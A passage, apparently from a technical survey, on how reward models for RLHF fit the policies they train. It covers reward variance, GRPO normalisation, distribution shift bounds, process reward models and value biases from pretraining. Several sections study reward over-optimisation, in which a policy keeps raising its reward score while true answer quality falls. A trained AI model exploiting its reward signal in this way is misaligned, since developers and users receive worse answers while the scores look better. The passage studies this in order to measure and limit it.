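All four Llama policies did best with a Llama-based reward model, but this is only weak support for matching families. The GRM reward model from Llama 3.2 3B was also the best for Pythia 2.8B, by a wider margin than for any of the three Llama policies where it came first. The two Llama-based reward models are also larger than the other two, which may explain their better results.

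Variance doesn't explain well which reward model worked best either. For Pythia 1B, the best reward model had the lowest variance of the four. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it always raised the score it gave by the most, yet it was the worst choice for both Pythia models. It correctly ranked only 64% to 68% of pairs of the policies' answers, compared with 70% to 76% for the others. A reward model therefore needs both enough variance and enough accuracy to teach a policy well.

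### Variance with a shared base

RM-Gemma-2B shares no weights with Pythia or Llama, yet it separated their answers more than the other reward models did. A mismatched base therefore doesn't necessarily lead to low reward variance.

A shared base doesn't guarantee high variance either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward models differed only in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers, and their reward variances ranged from 0.31 to 0.63.

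The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance in these figures is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't teach the policy anything because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it gets.

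The experiment also included a reward model that ranked all answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.11. The researchers made it by dividing ArmoRM's scores for half of the prompts by 1,000. It raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Even with ArmoRM's unaltered scores, which had a variance of 0.26, the policy improved more slowly in the first couple of epochs than it did with some of the trained reward models. Longer training with an imperfect reward model can reverse this early lead through over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

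The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different SFT data and with another model as the source of the true reward. The table shows the correlation coefficient between variance and the gains after one epoch.

| Set-up | Variance and gain in the reward used for training | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance combined with accuracy, and gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
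| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, SFT on the reward model's data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different source of true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Variance predicts the rise in the training reward well, but this is partly arithmetic, because the same change in the policy produces a larger gain in score when a reward model spaces its scores more widely. Developers care about true reward, and its link to variance was strong in only one of the four set-ups. Each correlation also rests on only a few reward models.

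### Best-of-N and the PPO gap

Low variance does no harm in best-of-N sampling, because the method uses only the ranking. If P writes 16 answers, answer a appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. Both reward models in the example pick a whenever it appears, so they do equally well. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that no reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-N.

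Low variance could therefore explain why the Llama-based reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiments did better at best-of-N than at PPO. However, nobody appears to have published the reward variances for those runs, so this explanation is a guess. Malik and colleagues point instead to the difference between on-policy data (answers the policy writes during training) and off-policy data (answers from other sources).

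Their extra runs with a weaker KL penalty don't rule out low variance as an explanation. Weakening the penalty has much the same effect as scaling up the scores, and in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests, such scaling didn't change which reward models taught well. Someone could check the variance directly, without any training, by sampling ten answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT to each of a few hundred prompts, scoring them with each reward model, putting the scores on a common scale and comparing the variances.

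### Does normalisation remove the problem?

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the three-answer example, this makes the two reward models identical for P, because only two answers are involved and their advantages after the division are the same whether the gap is 0.05 or 0.95. Variance would then seem to be a problem only for methods that skip this step.

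The objection would hold if scores had no noise, but real scores also depend on features unrelated to quality, such as wording or length. Suppose these features add a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every score. Reward model 1 then scores b above a in about 36% of comparisons, while reward model 2 almost never does. Dividing the scores enlarges the error and the gap by the same factor, so it can't correct the ranking. When scores are noisy, a reward model with low variance on a policy's answers therefore also has low accuracy in ranking them.

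*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language model agents, derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate. With $K$ sampled answers, the expected squared error is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big],$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is a noise term, $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the reward variance and $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. With everything else equal, the limit for P is about 360 times higher with reward model 1 than with reward model 2.

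Experiments support the point about noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained policies using GRPO and a Bradley-Terry style reward, with and without the division. Leaving it out improved the quality and variety of the answers. When the reward was sparse and noise-free, the division made little difference.

Razin and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with GRPO, and the best reward model still depended on the policy. For Pythia 1B, the GRM reward model built on Gemma 2 raised the true reward by 0.131, and the one built on Llama 3.2 raised it by 0.067. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the Llama-based one was slightly ahead, at 0.159 against 0.150. These runs seem to have used only two answers per prompt. If so, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two rewards and leaves little more than which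 answer scored higher. The differences between reward models then probably come from how they rank each policy's answers rather than from reward variance.

Other projects change the rewards themselves. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes increasing the variance of a reward model's scores before GRPO uses them. *GOPO* (2026) instead trains only on the ranks of the answers, which would also make the two reward models in the example equivalent. On a summarisation task, GOPO reached GRPO's final reward in fewer steps, and an early GOPO policy won 52% of comparisons with the final GRPO policy. The policy and the reward model in that test both came from Qwen3 8B, so it doesn't show whether ranks would help a policy and reward model with different base models.

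### Does better ranking still mean better training?

Razin and colleagues prove that reward models that teach well and ones that teach badly exist at almost every level of accuracy. Several studies still found that accuracy predicts training results fairly well. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared many measures and found that accuracy and similar measures were the best predictors. Its benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.77 with results after training.

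Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, ran PPO with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. On a mixed test set, the reward models were 46%, 70%, 72% and 78% accurate, and the trained policies' scores rose in the same order, from −8.5 to −8.2, −7.7 and −7.5. But on helpfulness prompts, the reward model with 71% accuracy produced a better policy than the one with 80%.

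Much of the disagreement between studies probably comes from the range of reward model accuracies they tested. One of these four reward models did worse than guessing, and almost any measure would separate it from a good one. Among reasonably accurate reward models, as in the RewardBench 2 runs, accuracy is a much weaker predictor of results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which used Llama 3 8B Instruct as the policy, found that more accurate reward models generally gave better results, but that results varied considerably at similar accuracy. The link was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO.

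A reward model can do better on fixed test sets and still produce a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges did better on fixed test sets, but the judges that answer at once produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, and that difference could be due to chance.

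Some ranking errors also matter less than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy predicted training results better when the measure accounted for how much harm each error does. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's prompts, which differ from the training prompts, correlated negatively with the results.

### Disagreement between models with the same base

A reward model can also look accurate on a test set but misjudge the answers of the policy it trains, even when the two share a base. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten policies and ten reward models, all from Llama 2 7B, and ran PPO on the pairs. To vary quality, they trained the policies on 50 to 10,000 examples and the reward models on 50 to 100,000 comparisons, and included one untuned version of each. The questions came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and GPT-4 graded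 the trained policies' answers. Improving either the policy or the reward model improved the results up to a point, after which further improvements made no difference.

To find out why, Lu and colleagues asked people with expertise in computer science to choose the better of two policies' answers to each of 1,000 questions. The best reward model disagreed with their choices on 35% to 40% of the pairs (the paper gives both figures). Random choice would disagree on 50%, and even an ideal reward model would disagree on some pairs because people disagree with one another. Larger models didn't help. Agreement with the human choices was 60.5% with Llama 2 7B, 60.7% with 13B and 60.4% with 70B.

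Lu and colleagues then devised SEAM, an automatic measure of how badly a reward model and a policy fit together on a given prompt. It starts from a good answer $y^*$ and a set of worse answers $y_i$, and adds up the reward model's mistakes, weighted by how likely the policy is to write each worse answer:

$$\text{SEAM}(x) = \sum_i \pi(y_i\mid x)\,\max\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y^*),\,0\big).$$

In practice, they replace the probability with the average log-probability per token, which makes each prompt's value negative, and treat the prompts with the lowest values as the worst. Taken literally, this reverses the weighting. For the same mistake, an answer with an average log-probability of −9 lowers the value more than one with −2, although the policy is far less likely to write it.

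The measure was still useful, because removing the 20% of prompts that scored worst on it improved PPO's results by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. The best version of the measure used worse answers written by GPT-4, and the weakest used adversarial text, which the policy would almost never produce.

All the models in this study had the same base, so the study can't show whether a different base would have increased or reduced disagreement. The worst 20% of prompts were largely the same for different pairs. The lists for the best pair and the fifth-best pair overlapped by 64%, compared with 20% expected by chance. Much of the trouble therefore seems to come from prompts that are hard for all of these pairs.

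## Must the reward model be trained on the policy's own prompts and answers?

A reward model's preference data may or may not suit the policy, regardless of which base model the reward model uses. On fixed test pairs, changing the preference data usually affects accuracy more than changing the base model. But even data from the policy itself become outdated, because reinforcement learning changes the policy's answers.

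### Shifts in prompts, answers and domains

A reward model learns from one distribution of prompts and answers and then has to score another. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe the two distributions in roughly this way:

$$D_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x), \qquad D_{\pi}(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y\mid x).$$

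Here $\rho_{\text{label}}$ is the distribution of prompts in the preference data, and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the model, or mixture of models, that wrote the answers. The policy $\pi$ receives prompts from $\rho$.

Prompts shift when $\rho$ differs from $\rho_{\text{label}}$, for example when coding questions make up 5% of the preference data but half of the PPO prompts. Answers shift when the policy writes differently from the models that produced the answers in the preference data. A new domain, such as medical advice instead of casual chat, usually changes both and may also change what people consider a good answer.

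The cost of a shift is the difference between two error rates. Let $\text{Err}_D(r)$ be the probability that reward model $r$ wrongly ranks two answers to the same prompt when both come from distribution $D$. The gap is then

$$\text{Gap} = \text{Err}_{D_\pi}(r) - \text{Err}_{D_{\text{train}}}(r).$$

A reward model might misrank 25% of pairs that resemble its training data but 40% of the policy's pairs. A developer who tests it only on held-out preference data would measure the 25% error rate and miss the 15-point gap.

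Suppose answers improve with length up to 300 words and then get worse. The preference data contain only answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, so the longer answer is better in every pair. The reward model learns to give one point per 100 words.

| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score | In the preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 300 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
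| 400 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 500 | 1 | 5 | No |

The reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly for a policy that writes 100 to 300 words, but ranks every pair wrongly for a policy that already writes answers of 300, 400 and 500 words, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. PPO would then push the second policy towards 500 words, the worst of its three lengths.

Starting the reward model from the policy's checkpoint would not by itself keep it from learning that longer answers are better, because nothing in the preference data contradicts that rule. A few comparisons between 300-word and 500-word answers in which the shorter one is preferred would contradict it.

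Real preference datasets differ in similar ways. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, people preferred the longer answer in 59% of pairs. In RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, the longer answer won only 34% of the time. A reward model that always chose the longer answer would do slightly better than guessing on the first dataset and worse than guessing on the second. The average length of the preferred answers also varies, from 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data to 389 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3.

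### A limit on the damage

Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far a reward model's average score can be from the true average reward on the policy's answers. With both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[r^*]\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi(x,y)}{D_{\text{train}}(x,y)}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

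$L_{\text{train}}$ is the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, and $C$ measures how poorly the training data cover what the policy writes. $C$ is 1 if the policy's distribution matches the training distribution, and it grows when the policy often writes answers that are rare in the training data.

Suppose that 5% of the answers in the preference data are long, that 80% of the policy's answers are long, and that nothing else differs. Long answers are then 16 times as common under the policy, and short ones about 0.21 times as common. The average of the squared ratios is 0.05 × 16² + 0.95 × 0.21², or about 12.8, so $C$ is about 3.6. A typical error of 0.1 in training could grow to as much as 0.36 on the policy's answers. If the data contained no long answers, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would put no limit on the error.

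Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. This separation is useful because the two kinds of shift need different remedies. New prompts fix a shift in prompts, but a shift in answers requires labeling answers closer to the policy's own.

The bound is a worst case, and the paper's main text does not test it experimentally. It is also very loose for long answers, because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If each token contributed a factor of 1.01 to the average squared ratio, 500 tokens would give about 145, and $C$ would be about 12. The bound would then allow an error of 1, the largest possible on this scale, for any typical training error above about 0.083.

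$C$ does not include the base model, which can reduce the training error and help a reward model judge unfamiliar answers much better than in the worst case. A large $C$ therefore means that the data don't rule out error, but the error may not occur.

### Why matched data become outdated

A policy that starts with short answers can run into the same problem later. In the length example, PPO first lengthens its answers from 100 words towards 300, and quality improves. But the answers vary in length, so some soon reach 400 words, and the reward model scores those highest. PPO makes them more common, which makes answers of 500 words more likely. The average score keeps rising while quality falls.

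Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of over-optimisation at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

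They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the divergence used in the KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell along these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

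The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at a distance of 2, which is a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so it reaches the peak at about 150 samples per prompt. Picking from more samples would raise the score but make the answers worse. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at a distance of about 2.7, and by 7.4 the policy has lost all its gains.

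Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-N curve using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute the $\alpha$ term partly to noise, since choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. They think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers outside the reward model's training distribution, and give answer length as an example. Larger reward models had smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its answers got worse. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

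The small reward models had learned from the policy's own answers, and every model in the experiment used the GPT-3 design, so both the data and the model family matched at the start. Over-optimisation still occurred, and the policy's size made little difference to when it occurred. With the same reward model, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance.

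A KL penalty helped in these runs only by slowing changes to the policy, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their settings.

### Later work on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs even when the policy and its reward model share all their trained weights, the closest match possible. In DPO, there is no separate reward model, and the implicit reward comes from the policy's own probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, did about as well as the formula, so its exact form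 may not matter much.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they prove that a policy's gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

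$K$ is how far the policy may move, measured as KL divergence, and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The constant $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4, so letting the policy move beyond a KL divergence of 6.4 can't raise the limit further. If $p$ is ten times smaller, the logarithm falls to 4.1 and the highest possible gain falls by about a fifth. In this model, having less relevant data has nearly the same effect as having less data, so a developer can largely compensate by collecting more.

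That conclusion depends on the proof's generous assumption that the reward model gives an average score to answers the comparisons provide no information about. The gain therefore levels off once the data are used up. The reward model in the length example does worse, confidently giving unfamiliar answers high scores, and more comparisons between short answers would only strengthen this mistake.

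To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. It labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers from Qwen3 4B Instruct, and smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. For the smallest model, the best gain from best-of-N followed the square root of $\log M$ with an R² of 0.992. A curve in plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy.

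Either way, returns on data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. Because these tests selected or reweighted the original policy's answers instead of training a policy, they don't cover the drift that makes a reward model outdated during PPO.

### Fresh comparisons from the latest policy

The direct remedy is to label new answers as the policy changes, as Meta did for Llama 2 to keep its reward models accurate.

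*Llama 2* reports that the comparisons arrived in weekly batches and that Meta held out 1,000 from each batch as test data. Each week's batch added more training data as well as fresher answers, so the results can't show how much the fresher answers helped on their own.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances from successive rounds add up. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, its final reward is

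$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that moves a distance of 4 in one round gains about 1.2. If it moves the same distance in four rounds of 1, it gains 1 per round, or 4 in total. The formula can't hold for very many rounds, because the predicted gain would grow without limit. Replacing old comparisons with equally noisy new ones also won't remove the loss that noise causes through its effect on $\alpha$.

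### Should the answers be the policy's own or better ones?

The policy's own answers are relevant, but they are only as good as the policy. A stronger model can write better answers, but they differ more from what the policy would write. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, tested this trade-off with DPO, where the same preference pairs train the policy and define its implicit reward. They compared pairs written by the policy with pairs written by Qwen2.5 72B Instruct. In both cases, an outside reward model scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

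The better source of answers depended on how much post-training the policy had already had. For a Mistral 7B model that had only been through SFT, Qwen's answers worked better. The policy's own answers worked better for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which had been through extensive post-training.

They propose a compromise in which the stronger model writes the first few tokens and the policy finishes the answer. A prefix of fewer than ten tokens raised the answers' scores noticeably while keeping most of the text in the policy's own style. This evidence doesn't apply directly to a separate reward model, which only has to rank answers, not learn to write them. But it does show that the policy's own answers aren't always the best training data.

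The prompts used in PPO matter too, even when the reward model stays the same. In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies against an existing 304-million-parameter reward model. For training prompts, they used either real users' prompts from Chatbot Arena (a public site for comparing chatbots), artificial prompts designed to resemble them, or prompts from FLAN (a collection of older language tasks). They then tested each policy on real users' prompts.

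The artificial prompts worked about as well as the real ones, while the FLAN prompts gave lower rewards and fewer wins against the starting policy. Matching the PPO prompts to the users' prompts therefore improved the results, but it did not stop over-optimisation. With both the real prompts and the privacy-protected artificial ones, the reward kept rising late in training while the policy got worse at following instructions.

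### From one preference dataset to another

The experiments by Le and colleagues allow a direct comparison between the effects of changing a reward model's training data and changing its base model. They trained reward models on each of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested each one on all three datasets in its category. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B as base models.

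They were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, where a small model supplies the labels for a larger one. But they also trained the larger models on the datasets' original labels, which isolates the effect of the shift. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama-based reward models trained this way.

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
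|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 judged 61.0% of the pairs in Anthropic Helpful correctly, compared with 72.6% for one trained on Anthropic Helpful itself, a difference of nearly 12 points. Averaged over both categories and both base models, training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. Replacing the original labels with a weaker model's labels lowered it by only another 1.2 points with the simplest method.

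Changing the base model had much less effect. Across the 18 combinations of training and test data, the Llama and Qwen reward models differed by an average of 1.3 points and never by more than 3.8. On average, a developer would therefore gain less from choosing the better of these two bases than from finding preference data closer to the target.

But the reward model trained on matching data did not always score highest. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the Llama-based reward model trained on that dataset scored 89.3%, while those trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on RAIL scored 92.6% and 96.5%. The reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored only 81.2% on RAIL, compared with 91.1% for the one trained on RAIL. Training on the closest data is a sensible default, but developers should still test alternatives.

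These datasets differ in their labelling rules as well as their prompts and answers. Anthropic asked people to choose between two answers, HelpSteer3 collected graded preferences from several people, and UltraFeedback used scores from GPT-4. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect disagreement about what makes an answer good. Collecting the policy's own answers would not fix that if the labels came from the wrong people or followed the wrong instructions.

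### Reward models for single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, such as a line in a proof, instead of only the finished answer. A search can use these scores to drop unpromising attempts early. Whether the reward model must match the policy depends on what its scores mean.

When people label each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, the label doesn't depend on which policy wrote the step. The reward model may then have trouble scoring another policy only because that policy may write its steps differently. To avoid the cost of human labels, many developers instead have a policy finish the solution many times from each step. The step's score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer, so it depends on the policy that finished the solutions.

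Suppose a problem can start with a difficult integral or a longer but easier substitution. A strong policy solves it 90% of the time after choosing the integral and 80% after the substitution. A weaker policy succeeds 20% of the time with the integral and 60% with the substitution. A process reward model trained on the strong policy's attempts will score the integral higher, which is correct for that policy. If the same reward model guides the weaker policy, it will steer that policy toward the integral and a 20% chance of success instead of 60%. This can happen without any mathematical error in the reward model, because its scores reflect the strong policy's chances of success.

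Human labels did not remove the problem in practice. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues first trained a reward model on PRM800K, OpenAI's public set of human labels for solution steps written by GPT-4. It worked poorly on solutions from Google's PaLM 2, and even best-of-N could exploit its weaknesses. They attributed this to differences between the two models' solutions and trained a new process reward model on PaLM 2's own attempts.

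*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested several process reward models with policies from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The best search method depended on both the policy and the reward model. Some reward models transferred badly, but others, built from Qwen models, also worked well for Llama policies. Training on a policy's own steps is therefore the safer choice, though a good process reward model can sometimes guide a policy from another family.

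### Transfer between languages

Changing the language is an extreme shift in both prompts and answers. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to improve policies in another, for summarisation and open-ended dialogue. People preferred the improved policies to the original ones in up to about 70% of comparisons. Sometimes a reward model trained in a different language gave better results than one trained in the policy's language.

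The coverage measure $C$ would be enormous here, since English preference data contain almost no answers in German or Russian. The transfer worked because the reward models started from multilingual base models and because much of what makes a summary good is the same in any language. A rule about accuracy can carry over, for example, though one about polite forms of address may not. Large differences in wording therefore matter less than the worst-case bound suggests, if the base model can detect the same qualities in both languages.

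### Can broad data replace matching?

A developer can also train one reward model on answers from many different models and hope that every policy will resemble some of them. The definition of $C$ supports this idea. If a fraction $c$ of the answers in the preference data comes from the policy, then no answer can be more than $1/c$ times as common under the policy as in the data. With the prompts unchanged, this gives

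$$C \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

If the policy wrote 10% of the answers, $C$ is at most about 3.2, whoever wrote the other 90%. If the policy wrote only 1%, $C$ is at most 10. The preference data can therefore provide some protection even when most of the answers come from other sources.

Broad data can also cover answers that the policy will write only later. In the length example, a model that already writes long answers can supply the comparison that reveals the problem with 500-word answers, while a policy that now writes 100 to 300 words can't. The results for POLAR in an earlier section fit this view, since its reward models learned from answers by many models and then improved policies from three families.

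Skywork went furthest with ordinary preference pairs, selecting about 26 million from a pool of 40 million to train its Skywork-Reward-V2 models (2025). It used both human checks and automatic labelling to choose them. The models lead several benchmarks but do much worse when the right answer depends on an unusual request.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built such a test from 1,097 tasks. For each task, several language models wrote four answers in different styles, and a new prompt was then written to suit each answer. When the task was to define armed robbery, a short, formal answer suited a request for a legal definition, and a long, casual one suited a talk for teenagers.

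Skywork's V2 model built from Qwen3 8B was the best of 24 reward models. It chose correctly in 70% of pairs and picked the right answer out of four about 49% of the time, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Skywork's V2 model built from Llama 3.1 8B reached 68.0% on pairs, only 3.3 points more than an earlier Skywork model from the same base. The gain between Skywork's earlier and later models was almost 15 points on factuality in RewardBench 2.

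More data thus improved one skill far more than another. The labels in most preference datasets favor general quality, so even a very large dataset may contain few examples in which a casual answer should beat a more rigorous one. A developer whose users ask for casual answers would need to add comparisons in which those answers are preferred.

Malik and colleagues got weaker Tulu policies when they trained the reward model on Skywork's older pairs alone. That set had only 80,000 pairs, so the result doesn't show whether 26 million pairs would make data on the policy's own prompts unnecessary.

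## What does a reward model keep from its base model's pretraining?

Preference data can teach a reward model only about differences that appear in its comparisons. People who compare chatbot answers rarely have to choose between one that praises freedom and one that praises love, so their choices carry little information about which should score higher. A reward model still gives the two answers different scores, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) traces this difference to the base model. The base model also affects results on RewardBench 2, but an accuracy benchmark like that would miss this difference because neither answer is wrong.

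### Scoring the whole vocabulary

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier project. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores ranks the whole vocabulary, so the researchers don't have to guess in advance which words will matter.

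They applied the search to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. One developer had trained two of them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B gave its highest scores to variants of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with the rare word "felicity". The one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of computer code.

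For each pair of reward models, the researchers also measured how similarly the two ranked the tokens. Whether the pair shared a base model explained 27% of the variance in this similarity, but much less once the analysis included the models' positions on the original RewardBench. In the combined regression, closeness in rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and a shared base only 0.05. But the two factors are hard to separate in this sample, because the three largest Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th and all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th.

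The search also found a simpler trace of pretraining. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common English words, even for the prompt about the worst thing ever. Human preferences don't obviously explain this, but learning to predict text involves learning how common each word is.

### Agency and communion

The 2026 study measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using psychologists' distinction between agency, which concerns a person's own goals and abilities, and communion, which concerns relationships with others. A dictionary compiled by experts lists words for each, such as "success" and "skills" for agency and "friends" and "family" for communion. Christian and colleagues used ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models, to rank these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

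On the positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, as it should if the scores reflect something like values and not a general tendency to score certain words highly. The family averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed normal distributions, a random result from the family with the higher average would outrank one from the other family about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the families didn't differ.

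The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models differ in degree, since both had more communion words than agency words, on average, among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 2.3 agency words and 3.7 communion words, while the Gemma-based models averaged no agency words and five communion words. The 54 prompts are close paraphrases of two questions, so the strength of the comparison depends mainly on the ten reward models and much less on the number of prompts.

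A second dictionary, of words for moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so those differences may have more to do with how each family handles the words than with what it treats as good.

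A policy normally writes answers much longer than one word. In the earlier project, Christian and colleagues used an automatic search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but nobody has shown how strongly these leanings affect the scores of ordinary answers several paragraphs long.

### Tracing the difference back

If the leanings come from the base models, those models should show them before they are trained into reward models. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to the dictionary's nouns as the next word after each prompt. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions that had only been through pretraining showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts.

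They also compared the two families by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. With the KL-penalised goal of RLHF, the best possible policy has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

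The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula also works for two models that share no training history. For example, it can give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. This is an implicit reward model because no network was trained to produce the scores.

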